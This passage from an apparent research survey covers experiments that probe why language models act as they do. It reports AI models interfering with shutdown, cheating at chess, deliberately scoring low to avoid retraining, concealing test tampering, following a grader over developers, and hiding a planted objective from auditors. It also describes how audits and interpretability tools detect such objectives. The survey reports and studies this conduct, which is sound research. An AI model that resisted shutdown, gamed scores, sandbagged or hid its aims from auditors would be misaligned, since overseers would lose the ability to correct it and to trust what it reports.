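A tester can also ask a model to edit an input so that its own answer would change, then check whether the answer changes. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) gave Llama 3.1 70B an arithmetic problem about the weight of a box of sweets, and it correctly answered 16 pounds. They then asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. The model changed one number, which made the correct answer 22. When given the revised problem in a fresh conversation, it answered 26.

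Across seven models, no more than 13% of these revised sums produced the intended answer in a fresh conversation. When the earlier exchange stayed in the prompt, 17% to 86% did. Testing in the same conversation would therefore greatly overestimate how well the models can predict their own answers, because a model can repeat the target it has just read. Arithmetic is also a poor test of this ability, since a model may fail because it miscalculates the sum.

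The income predictions in the experiment by Mayne and colleagues avoid that problem. The team also tested predictions about heart disease and house prices. When asked to change a house's details so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house allowed, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, 46% of the time. That answer is correct but shows almost nothing about where the model's prediction crosses $1.5 million. Even when the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models found it only 15% of the time on average.

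### Explanations that help to predict behaviour

Harry Mayne, who led that experiment, later reached a more favourable conclusion with another team. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict its answers to similar questions. The observers were five other language models. Each saw, for example, a patient's details and the tested model's diagnosis, and had to predict its diagnosis of a patient who differed in one or two respects. The researchers compared the observers' accuracy with and without the explanation:

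$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

An observer whose accuracy rises from 70% to 80% makes a third fewer errors, which counts as a gain of 33%. The gains ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models tested, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Explanations also misled all five observers in 5% to 15% of cases. GPT-5.2, for example, let a car run into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. The gain averaged 6% on moral dilemmas like this one, compared with 43% on diagnosing diabetes.

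An explanation might help an observer only because it is a sensible account of why anyone would give that answer. To check, the team replaced each model's explanations with ones from models in other families that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations worked better in every family, but only slightly. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. The difference is evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves, but explanations from models without that knowledge gave about nine-tenths of the benefit.

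People seem to benefit less from a model's explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Reading its explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4% and their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help, but accuracy rose so little that the added confidence looks more like a danger than a benefit.

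These results are compatible with what Arcuschin and colleagues found. Suppose a lending model cites applicants' debts in its explanations, and debts determine most of its decisions. The explanations will help an observer predict those decisions even if an applicant's religion shifts the approval rate by 4 percentage points and the model never mentions it. Omitting an effect of that size barely lowers the average accuracy of the predictions, although the effect matters a great deal to the applicants whose outcomes it changes.

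### Whether outputs can test an explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all these tests measure self-consistency, which is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A faithful explanation describes the process that produced the answer, but the tests only compare outputs with other outputs. The answer and the explanation could agree even if different parts of the network produced them.

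To support this, they ran existing tests on 11 open models. Different tests rated the same model's explanations on the same task as faithful anywhere from 1% to 65% of the time. GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, passed Turpin's hint test nearly every time because it ignored the hints.

The disagreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tests measure different things. For instance, one checks whether a model mentions a hint, while another checks whether the model needs its written steps to reach the answer. A model could easily mention the hint without needing the steps, or need the steps without mentioning the hint. But the scores do show that the result of a single test isn't a measure of faithfulness in general.

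A match between the factors a model cites and the factors that change its output supports the claim that the model reasons as it says, but can't prove it. A lending model that uses a shortcut may have separately learned to write what a good banker would say, and its outputs could match those of a model that weighs an applicant's debts.

A failed test, by contrast, can show that an explanation is wrong. GPT-3.5's explanations for the nursing job implied that only skills and age mattered. That is a claim about how its answers depend on the question, so swapping the candidates' sexes tests it directly. The swap showed that sex affected the answers, which refutes the claim whatever happened inside the model. The model may still have used skills and age, so the test refutes only the claim that nothing else mattered.

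A model's explanation can be incomplete without being made up. Claude may have refused the Caucasian janitor because it did find his income suspicious, with his ethnicity affecting only how suspicious it looked. If a provider lets users write the start of a model's reply, a tester could give Claude the African American version of the application and begin the reply with the reasoning that called the income suspicious. If Claude then refused the loan, the written reasoning would be helping to determine the decision. If it still approved the loan, ethnicity would be affecting the decision other than through the written reasoning.

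## Experiments that separate rival explanations of an agent's behaviour

The reasons behind a model's behaviour matter most when it works as an agent, taking a series of steps on a computer with little supervision, and does something its users have forbidden. It may have misread an instruction or be pursuing a goal nobody gave it, and these problems need different fixes. The model's own explanation may leave out the real cause, so researchers list several explanations that would each account for the behaviour, find a change to the input for which these predict different results, and test it.

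Counting how often a behaviour occurs is rarely enough to separate rival explanations of it. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that interferes with shutdown procedures less often than other models do. It may have a weaker tendency to preserve itself, or it may just be less inclined to interfere with any process people have set up. A tester could separate these explanations by varying whether interference would actually prevent the shutdown. If the model interferes to preserve itself, it should do so less when interference wouldn't prevent the shutdown.

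Järviniemi and colleagues varied whether a forbidden action would achieve its purpose, testing 23 models in 11 scenarios. This made little difference to how often the models took the action, which is some evidence that they weren't acting mainly to achieve that purpose. But the cue showing whether the action would work was often subtle, and the models may have missed it.

### Resisting shutdown

The best-known dispute of this kind began with an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI agents. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models easy maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. Three OpenAI models sometimes did so even when the prompt told them to allow the shutdown.

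*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several of the models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with their shutdown to complete the task. Some did so in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) looked for the cause with a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to collect a series of maths problems and then submit all its answers. Partway through, it was told that asking for the next problem would shut it down, so obeying meant failing the task.

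Without advance warning of a shutdown, Gemini complied in only 7% of runs by immediately asking for the next problem. The researchers counted any other action as non-compliance, including an attempt to save its work first, so the other 93% were not necessarily all sabotage. When the prompt said in advance that a shutdown might come and that the model must allow it, compliance rose to 84%. When the prompt also said that this instruction took priority over all others, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied in all 1,000 runs where the prompt added that the model would be wiped and replaced.

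Rajamanoharan and Nanda had adjusted the wording while watching Gemini's behaviour, so they also tested it on o3 and o4-mini, which they hadn't used when making the adjustments. Both complied in all 500 runs of each version. In a further test, the order to shut down came only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time, even with the original instructions. The researchers concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than self-preservation did, though they didn't rule out a mild preference for survival.

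Palisade replied that it had never claimed the models had an overall survival motive, and that the resistance came largely from a drive to complete tasks. It also said that telling models to prioritise allowing the shutdown did not eliminate resistance in every model. The strongest of the four prompts in its 2025 tests said that allowing the shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer prompts reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still interfered.

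Google DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's prompts in their own set-up and confirmed that they worked less well than DeepMind's prompt. One possible reason is that DeepMind's prompt also explained how to comply. Gemini had sometimes done nothing, apparently because it treated inaction as the way to accept a shutdown.

The table shows what each explanation predicts about resistance, assuming that the motive is strong enough to override an instruction.

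| | Shutdown has clear priority | Shutdown comes after the task | Model learns it will never run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-preservation** | Continues | Continues | Rises |
| **Drive to finish the task** | Continues | Stops | No change |
| **Unclear instructions** | Stops | Stops | No change |
| **Result** | Stopped for DeepMind, continued in some models for Palisade | Stopped | Rose for Palisade, stayed at zero for DeepMind |
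| **Undecided** | Did clear wording remove confusion or override a drive? | Did a weak preference for survival give way to the order? | Did the threat or the drama raise resistance? |

The middle column is the best evidence against a strong survival drive, because the models had finished their work and still shut down. It cannot separate the other two explanations, because both predict compliance. The first column can separate them, but its results differ. Palisade's strongest prompt is hard to misread, so the models that still interfered probably had some drive to finish the task. Either explanation fits the models that complied with DeepMind's prompt.

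The prompt DeepMind used may explain why its result in the last column differs from Palisade's. Palisade warned that the computer held "the only copy of you" and that the model would "never run again" after a shutdown, and every model tested with this warning resisted substantially more. DeepMind's threat to wipe the model had no effect, but the researchers tested it only with a prompt that also gave shutdown clear priority. That instruction may have determined the model's behaviour and masked any effect of the threat.

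Palisade's result doesn't establish a survival motive either, because the warning made the scene more dramatic and less believable. In 89% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply in DeepMind's test with the advance warning, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was a puzzle. A useful control would be an equally dramatic warning that this computer will never start again but that copies of the model are running elsewhere. If resistance rose just as much, the threat to the model's survival would not explain the increase.

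In a sharper test, the tester would tell the model that it will never run again after it submits its answers. With no task left, only self-preservation predicts resistance. A model with a weak preference for survival might still obey a direct order, so the tester could give no order and offer two equally good ways to finish, one of which ends in a permanent shutdown.

In the comments on DeepMind's post, one critic argued that the distinction between the two motives matters less than this effort suggests, because resisting shutdown to finish a task is the very danger that theorists predicted. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system stays on, so an AI can resist shutdown without a separate wish to survive. One of the researchers replied that a model whose goals come from its instructions is a powerful and dangerous tool, but a model with goals that persist across conversations is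 a dangerous agent in its own right. A developer can restrain the first kind by stating in the prompt that shutdown comes first. They disagree mostly about which motives are dangerous, and either experimental result could leave that unresolved.

A commenter on Palisade's 2025 report suggested another cause. Developers train reasoning models on problems that a program scores automatically, and the models may act as if they were still being scored. The commenter rewrote the prompt so that the model would earn points for allowing the shutdown. In 100 runs per model, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown, and codex-mini did so once. This result fits the scoring explanation, but it fits the unclear-instructions explanation equally well, because the new prompt also made the priorities much clearer.

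### Cheating at games

Developers of closed models usually hide the models' full reasoning and internals, so outsiders can study little except the models' actions. Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026) investigated how much they could learn with such limited access about why GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro sometimes cheat. The models played chess and an enlarged version of noughts and crosses against opponents they could not beat without cheating.

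The researchers first tried to rule out two explanations that don't involve motives. A model might play fairly because it hasn't noticed that it could cheat, so they told each model to study how the game worked. It might also underestimate its opponent, so they gave it a practice game, which it lost.

They then gave the model an honest alternative to cheating: it could exchange points for a hint showing the best next move. A win earned 10 points, and a draw or a loss deducted 1. Without hints, each model cheated either almost always or almost never, so the researchers couldn't tell how strongly it was inclined to cheat. With hints, they could vary the number of points a hint required and see when the model switched between cheating and using hints.

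As the price of hints rose, all three models bought fewer and cheated more. A model that wins after buying one hint at a price of $c$ points scores $10-c$. At a price of 11, that score is −1, the same as for losing, and the three models almost never bought a hint. Three weaker models, o3-mini and two sizes of GPT-OSS, often still did, so a sensible calculation of points doesn't explain their choices.

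The stronger models weren't only maximising points either, at least if they expected cheating to work. Cheating would have earned the full 10 points, so a model maximising points would have had no reason to spend any on a hint. Kroiz and colleagues suggest that a reluctance to cheat may have competed with the pursuit of points, but they leave the question open.

Doubt about whether cheating would succeed could produce the same pattern. If a model thinks that it will work with probability $q$ and otherwise expects to lose, cheating is worth $10q-(1-q)=11q-1$ points on average. That is better than buying a hint whenever

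$$c > 11(1-q).$$

A model that gave cheating a 50% chance of working would therefore switch from buying hints to cheating at a price of 5.5, even if it had no scruples. To separate doubt from reluctance, a tester could make it obvious that cheating would work. A model that cared only about points would then not buy hints at any price, while one that was reluctant to cheat would still buy them if the price were low enough.

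When the researchers arranged for o3 and GPT-5 to win the practice game instead, both models cheated less and bought fewer hints in the official game. This suggests that they cheat partly because they expect to lose. But when the prompt only said that the model had won or lost a practice game, the difference mostly disappeared for o3 and shrank for GPT-5. A tester who had used only the prompt might have wrongly concluded that difficulty didn't affect o3's behaviour. The shutdown experiments have the same problem, since a model may read that it will be wiped and not act as if that were true.

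Kroiz and colleagues also measured the effect of a model's own earlier actions. They resumed a run 20 times from just before an action and 20 times from just after it. If the model cheats more often in the second set, the action made cheating more likely. In the four o3 runs they examined, the turning point came when o3 either tried to inspect its opponent's code or went straight to the practice game. Trying to inspect the code made cheating more likely, even though the attempt failed and gave o3 no new information.

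This narrows down when the decision formed but doesn't show why. The cause could be the attempt itself or the reasoning alongside it. GPT-5 showed no comparable pattern. With only 20 continuations from each point, an estimate near 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The researchers say they proved nothing about the models' thinking.

### Teaching a model opposite beliefs

A statement in the prompt may not change what a model believes, but further training might. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) used this approach to study whether models aim for high scores from their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs in training. A model that does what its developers want and one that does whatever the grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart,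 the researchers had to make the model believe that what the grader rewards differs from what the developers want.

Researchers trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that described what the grader and other parties preferred. The documents never showed an AI acting on these preferences, because the model might have imitated that behaviour.

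An early version of the method failed because it taught the model only one party's preference. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that European law favoured a certain coding style and inferred that the leadership would favour it too. The final method therefore gave two parties opposite preferences and swapped them in a second copy of the model.

In one test, the model could complete its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows the behaviour expected from different kinds of model and how often two versions of o3 broke the promise.

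| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| **Follows the grader** | Breaks it | Keeps it |
| **Follows the leadership** | Keeps it | Breaks it |
| **Ignores both** | Same rate | Same rate |
| **o3 early in training** | 40% | 24% |
| **o3 late in training** | 87% | 9% |

The late version clearly sided with the grader. The gap between its two copies was 78 points, compared with 16 for the early version. Both versions came from a training run without safety training, so these figures do not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

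The researchers tested whether the late version was simply better at absorbing the documents. They used harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, at four stages of training. Across these stages, the grader's influence grew relative to that of users, the leadership and European law. The results changed much less when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, although better absorption should have widened those gaps too.

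The researchers also had positive controls. Another group, Redwood Research, had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that learned to exploit its grader. In one coding test, this version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The method worked less well on a model that the researchers had trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They attribute this to weak training, which is plausible, but it still means that a single result from the method could be misleading.

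The tester must be able to train the model, so this is no longer a black-box test. Training also produces a new model, and the researchers have to assume that only the intended beliefs changed. Even a clear result doesn't show whether the model seeks reward for its own sake or pleases the grader to avoid modification and protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking.

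### When a behaviour disappears

If changing the prompt stops a behaviour, the prompt mattered, but other motives may also have been present. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues measured a case in which one motive masked another in *Why Did My Model Do That?*. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client was using its technology to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar, and the model disclosed concerns about this in 65% of runs.

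Moving the story to Sweden lowered the rate of speaking up only to 59%, a drop that could easily have been chance. But after the researchers removed most of the other reasons for speaking up, the same change lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. The country did matter, but the other reasons had hidden its effect. DeepMind's threat to wipe the model could also have had an effect that other reasons hid.

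The researchers also varied who would receive the email. If the wrong done to the minority were the model's only motive, it should have disclosed concerns to a regulator or a reporter at least as often as to an investor. It disclosed them in 88% of emails to the company's board and 65% to investors, but only 29% to a reporter and 23% to a regulator. Protecting people with money at stake was apparently part of the motive. Ethical concerns also mattered, since the rate for investors fell to 35% when the researchers replaced the ethically troubling content.

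An edit can also remove more than the tester intended. *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, by the same team, describes a maths test whose documentation said that models scoring above 50% would be retrained instead of deployed. DeepSeek R1 deliberately scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's reasoning suggested that it thought the user wanted a low score. Two versions revised to clear up this confusion cut the rate to 6.5% and 4.2%.

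The team concluded that confusion explained the behaviour entirely. However, one revision labelled the passage about retraining as something models should ignore, and the other said developers had removed it from what models see. Either revision could have clarified what the user wanted and also made R1 give less weight to the threat of retraining. A cleaner edit would leave the threat unchanged and add only that the user wants as many correct answers as possible.

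The opposite mistake is to read too much into a drop in forbidden behaviour. Such behaviour is often rare, so researchers adjust a scenario until it appears. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that almost any further change will then tend to lower the rate, because the scenario was chosen for its unusually high rate. If the change removes a threat to the model, the drop will look like evidence of self-preservation. They reduced this risk by using random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models when they adjusted their scenarios. Palisade says it found shutdown resistance on about its second attempt, so this is less of a concern there.

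Because nobody knows a model's true motives, *Model Incrimination* (2026) judges explanations by whether independent experiments agree. In an example from Singh and colleagues, R1 found a note admitting that someone had tampered with a test to keep AI out of weapons. R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs when the note came from an earlier copy of itself, but in 7.4% when it came from a human whistleblower. Concern about weapons can't explain the difference, since the reason for the tampering was the same in both cases.

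R1 might have trusted its own copy more, but its reasoning questioned the note about equally often in both cases. The researchers then repeatedly replaced sentences about the earlier copy while R1 was reasoning, and the rate of concealment fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that R1 was trying to be consistent with its earlier copy. The last experiment was possible only because R1's full reasoning can be read and edited, unlike that of GPT-5 or o3.

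## Checking counterfactual tests against a model's internals

Few testers can edit a model's reasoning while it writes, and fewer still can examine its weights. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that rigorous audits need access to the model's internals. They also call for "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built the system, such as its training data and internal test results. Later studies gave testers different levels of access to the same model, which provides some evidence about what each level adds.

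### A model with a hidden objective

An audit is easiest to judge when someone has deliberately planted the flaw it should find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even if users wouldn't want it. They used invented documents to teach it 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of these errors and trained it to conceal its objective.

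The model also exploited the other five errors, which suggests a general objective rather than just 47 separate habits. To test this, the researchers showed it news articles describing a new quirk, such as a fondness for blocks of code. The model adopted the quirks more often when the articles attributed them to reward models than to others, such as mathematicians. So even here, much of the evidence for the objective came from changing the input, although the researchers knew exactly what to change.

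Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model.

| Team | Access | How it found the invented documents | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Weights and training data | Examined internal features | 1.5 |
| **2** | Weights and training data | Queried the model, then examined internal features | 31 |
| **3** | Weights and training data, but no feature-finding tools | Queried the model, then searched the data | 10 |
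| **4** | Queries only | Did not find them | Over 70 |

The "features" came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many parts, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable theme. Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. One feature that responded to text about errors in reward models led the team to the invented documents.

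Team 3 succeeded without using its access to the weights, so the result is weaker evidence for the value of internals than it first appears. The team began the model's replies with words suggesting a private note about what not to mention, and the model sometimes continued with remarks about reward models and an Oxford study. Searching the training data for those terms would have revealed the documents, but the team found them slightly sooner through a name that happened to recur in the data. The training data was the only resource that all three successful teams used and Team 4 lacked.

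Team 1's speed is also weaker evidence than it looks. The organisers had planned a single team with feature-finding tools, and split it after one member solved the problem in 90 minutes. Marks and colleagues later used Team 1's own sentence in an ordinary search of the training data, which didn't involve the model, and one of the invented documents ranked 20th among millions. But the features worked in some cases where the search failed, such as when the starting point was a recipe with unwanted chocolate rather than a description of the problem.

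Team 4 found fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It could not rule out that developers had trained each behaviour directly, though anyone with the training data could see that they hadn't. The task was still possible with queries alone, because the model would describe the Oxford study in detail when asked about it by name. With only four teams, which differed in size and background, the exercise can't show how much each kind of access helps. The data may also have been unusually helpful, since real training data rarely contains documents that spell out a model's objective.

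Querying a model works much better when the tester knows every input that could matter. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries alone*, planted one flaw in each of 24 small models that predict the outcome of a stroke from 25 facts about the patient. One flaw reversed the effect of a known risk factor. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. It also wrote approximate formulas for two of the models without flaws. These reproduced 94.7% of the variation in the predictions when GPT-6 Astra had no access to the weights and 95.1% when it did.

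These conditions were favourable, since the flaws were large, the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for, and a simple script written for the purpose found all 24. Astra also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang had set a test in advance, and 60% of the reports they could check failed it, mostly because the effects were real but small.

*AuditBench* (2026) reports that, for language models with hidden behaviours, the best black-box tools beat every tool that reads internals. How much the tools that read internals helped depended on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. In one group of models, they raised an investigating agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, while in another they made almost no difference.

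### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planted behaviour may be unusually easy to detect inside a model. If researchers train a model to keep a word secret, for example, its internal activity may represent that word when nothing in the conversation mentions it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore looked for odd behaviour that had arisen by itself. Their software, CHIVE, works in four steps:

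1. It runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether a response shows the behaviour.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 experiments, collects new responses each time and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
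4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The agent suspected that the names caused the error, so it tried changing them. The table shows how often Gemma got the range wrong.

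| | "min" kept | "min" renamed |
|---|---|---|
| **"max" kept** | 87% | 7% |
| **"max" renamed** | 17% | 3% |

Neither name causes many errors without the other. The interaction contrast is

$$(87-7)-(17-3)=66 \text{ points},$$

so a tester who assumed that the two names had separate effects would have misunderstood the error. The agent also ruled out the surrounding code as the cause, because Gemma was wrong 93% of the time when it saw the function alone.

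Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effects of the edits and don't assume that the agent's explanations are correct. They count an edit as mattering if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as not mattering if the change was at most 15 points. These results can be used to score any other explanation of the behaviour by checking whether it helps an observer predict which edits matter.

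The researchers used this method to evaluate three tools that read a model's internal activity: a sparse autoencoder; an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activity; and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes that activity in words. The observers were AI agents that read the conversation and estimated the probability that a given edit would matter, either with one of the tools or with none. The table shows how often an observer would rank a randomly chosen edit that mattered above a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect prediction would score 1.

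| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conversation only** | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| **With activation oracle** | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| **With natural-language autoencoder** | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| **With sparse autoencoder** | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any observer, and two tools clearly made Gemini perform worse. The result was the same with a second target model, with more tool calls allowed, and without the quality filters.

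The observers did use the tools, and in one case this made a prediction worse. A model looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. From the conversation alone, Opus put the probability that the edit would change the behaviour at 0.56. The natural-language autoencoder then produced descriptions of famous streamers, so Opus concluded that the model had chosen xqc for his fame and lowered the probability to 0.32.

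This example illustrates a general problem. The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the observer could already see both in the conversation and needed the causal link between them. For edits that did matter, the natural-language autoencoder's output included that link in only 3 of 479 cases.

### What the negative result implies

CHIVE's results are strong evidence against reading a model's activity to infer what caused its behaviour. They are much weaker evidence about experiments that change the activity, which the researchers banned because an observer who could intervene might come close to running the test instead of predicting its result. The researchers also did not test methods that trace a computation through a model's weights.

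Internals were also least needed in these test cases, since anyone who can query the model can run the edit. Developers more often use these tools when no clean edit exists, such as to find out whether a model suspected that it was being tested. In a summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues concede this difference but don't find it very reassuring. A developer's report that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy", for example, is comforting only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions without that view, which is a counterfactual claim. The researchers recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive, and add that most published case studies don't show what a reader could have concluded from the conversation alone.

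The team also trained two Qwen models on CHIVE's results to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both became about as good at this as Opus 4.8, even on a new source of conversations. The training also helped with a task it hadn't covered, predicting whether removing a user's opinion about a moral dilemma would change the model's verdict. The smaller model initially answered yes every time. After training, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where that was true and 9% of those where it wasn't. The larger model still identified only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

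In a further experiment, the researchers trained a Llama model on the same records of Qwen's behaviour, and it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The reverse was also true. The models had apparently learned what kinds of edit tend to matter, which another model can learn too, rather than how to observe their own internals. Training them to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations were specific, confident and often wrong, so they misled strong observers, though they helped weak ones.

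### Where a suggestion acts

Changing a model's internals can reveal something that reading them does not. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave two small reasoning models moral dilemmas from Reddit and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. In half the prompts, the user added that they thought the writer was in the wrong. This lowered Gemma 4 E4B's agreement with the Reddit community from 76.2% to 72.6%, and a DeepSeek model's from 72.3% to 62.5%.

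This influence rarely appeared in the models' reasoning, as with the unacknowledged influences that other researchers have measured from outputs alone. A keyword search of 500 responses per model found acknowledgments of the suggestion in 4 of Gemma's responses and 113 of DeepSeek's, though it may have missed some. Not every response that omits the suggestion is misleading, because the suggestion probably left most answers unchanged.

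To see the influence in more detail, Im and colleagues ran a finished response through the model twice, once after the prompt with the suggestion and once after the prompt without it. Because the response was the same both times, they could compare the model's next-token probabilities without noise from sampling. This step needs only the probabilities, which a provider could reveal without releasing the weights.

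Locating the influence does require internals. The researchers trained a small add-on that altered the model's activity under one prompt so that its probabilities matched those under the other. The alterations that mattered most were often at the question itself and at "filler" tokens such as line breaks and punctuation. They then tested this finding on the original model by activation patching, which means copying activity from one run into the other. If $D$ is the original gap between the two sets of probabilities and $L$ is the gap after patching, the share of the gap that patching closes is

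$$1-\frac{L}{D}.$$

Patching the question and filler tokens closed 16.2% of the gap in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek, much more than patching the same number of random tokens did. This is good evidence that part of the suggestion's influence passes through tokens that contain none of the visible argument. But more than 80% of the gap remained in both models, and we can't tell what the model does with an influence just from knowing where it acts.

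Im and colleagues cite CHIVE's negative result and argue that methods based on internal activity can complement a model's written reasoning. The two sets of results are compatible. Activation patching is a counterfactual test too, but it changes the model's activity instead of its input. The researchers also knew what to look for, because they had inserted the suggestion themselves and seen the answers change. They did not test whether their findings would help predict the effect of a new edit.

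In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) changed a model's internal activity to look for bias in simulated decisions about trials, credit, college admissions and medical diagnoses. For example, they removed explicit signs of a person's sex and then pushed the model's activity in a direction associated with being male or female. The decisions often changed substantially, even where swapping words in the input had shown little or no bias.

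Like replacing "Jack" with "Doris", the push could change more than sex. The researchers intended the direction to include stereotypes about jobs and character too, so a change in the decision may reflect any of these. The push might also put the model in a state that no real application would cause. Cyberey and colleagues report that their method isolates the concept better than word swaps do. They also confirmed the bias with a different kind of change to the input. That makes their finding more credible, but it also means a better black-box test could have revealed the bias.

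### Whether a "moral" component responds to morality

Internal experiments depend on well-chosen inputs too. To find the parts of a model that handle morality, a researcher might compare its activity on moral and neutral prompts. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, show how this comparison can mislead. The prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" is about morality, asks for a judgement of someone's conduct and contains the word "morally", so a component that responds to the prompt could be detecting any of these.

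The researchers used 227 pairs of phrases to tell the possibilities apart. Five people who did not know the purpose of the study had checked the pairs. Some pairs differed morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others differed by another standard, such as etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host of a party) or prudence (inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip). A last group described things or situations and involved no judgment of anyone's conduct. Each pair appeared both with and without the word "morally".

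In each of 14 open models, the researchers had identified ten attention heads, components that carry information between tokens, as important for moral answers. They then copied each head's output from the better version of a phrase into the worse one and measured how much the answer changed. With the word "morally", the ten heads accounted for the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on pairs about etiquette, prudence and other standards (a ratio of 1.00, with a 97.5% confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.07). Without that word, the ratio was 0.90.

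The heads are therefore involved in more than moral judgement. They seem to serve evaluation in general, including judgements about whether something good or bad has happened to a person. Without the word "morally", they still had four to five times the effect of ten random heads, so they don't respond only to that word.

The result was different for features from sparse autoencoders. In one small Llama model, the researchers had found 91 features that distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones. They then swapped the prompts' endings and measured the features' average activity.

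| | Ends in "morally" | Ends in a neutral phrase |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral content** | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| **Neutral content** | 0.096 | 0.001 |

The four figures together show that these features respond mainly to the word. Moral content strengthens the response when the word is present but has almost no effect without it. A researcher who compared only 0.150 with 0.001 would probably call them moral features. The same factorial design separates race from class in a set of names.

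Despite these results, the models may still take morality into account. When asked what kind of matter a phrase was about, they favoured the human raters' chosen standard on 81% to 92% of the prompts. In seven of the eight models tested, removing the internal signal associated with morality weakened moral verdicts, but only by 2% to 11%. A model can therefore represent a consideration clearly even when that consideration has little effect on its answer.

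In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe how models often use several mechanisms in parallel for one task, some of them crude shortcuts and others more principled. Finding a mechanism that tracks the relevant considerations is therefore only partial evidence for the claim about the model's reasoning, because a shortcut may be contributing to the same answer.

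### How far the case for more access holds

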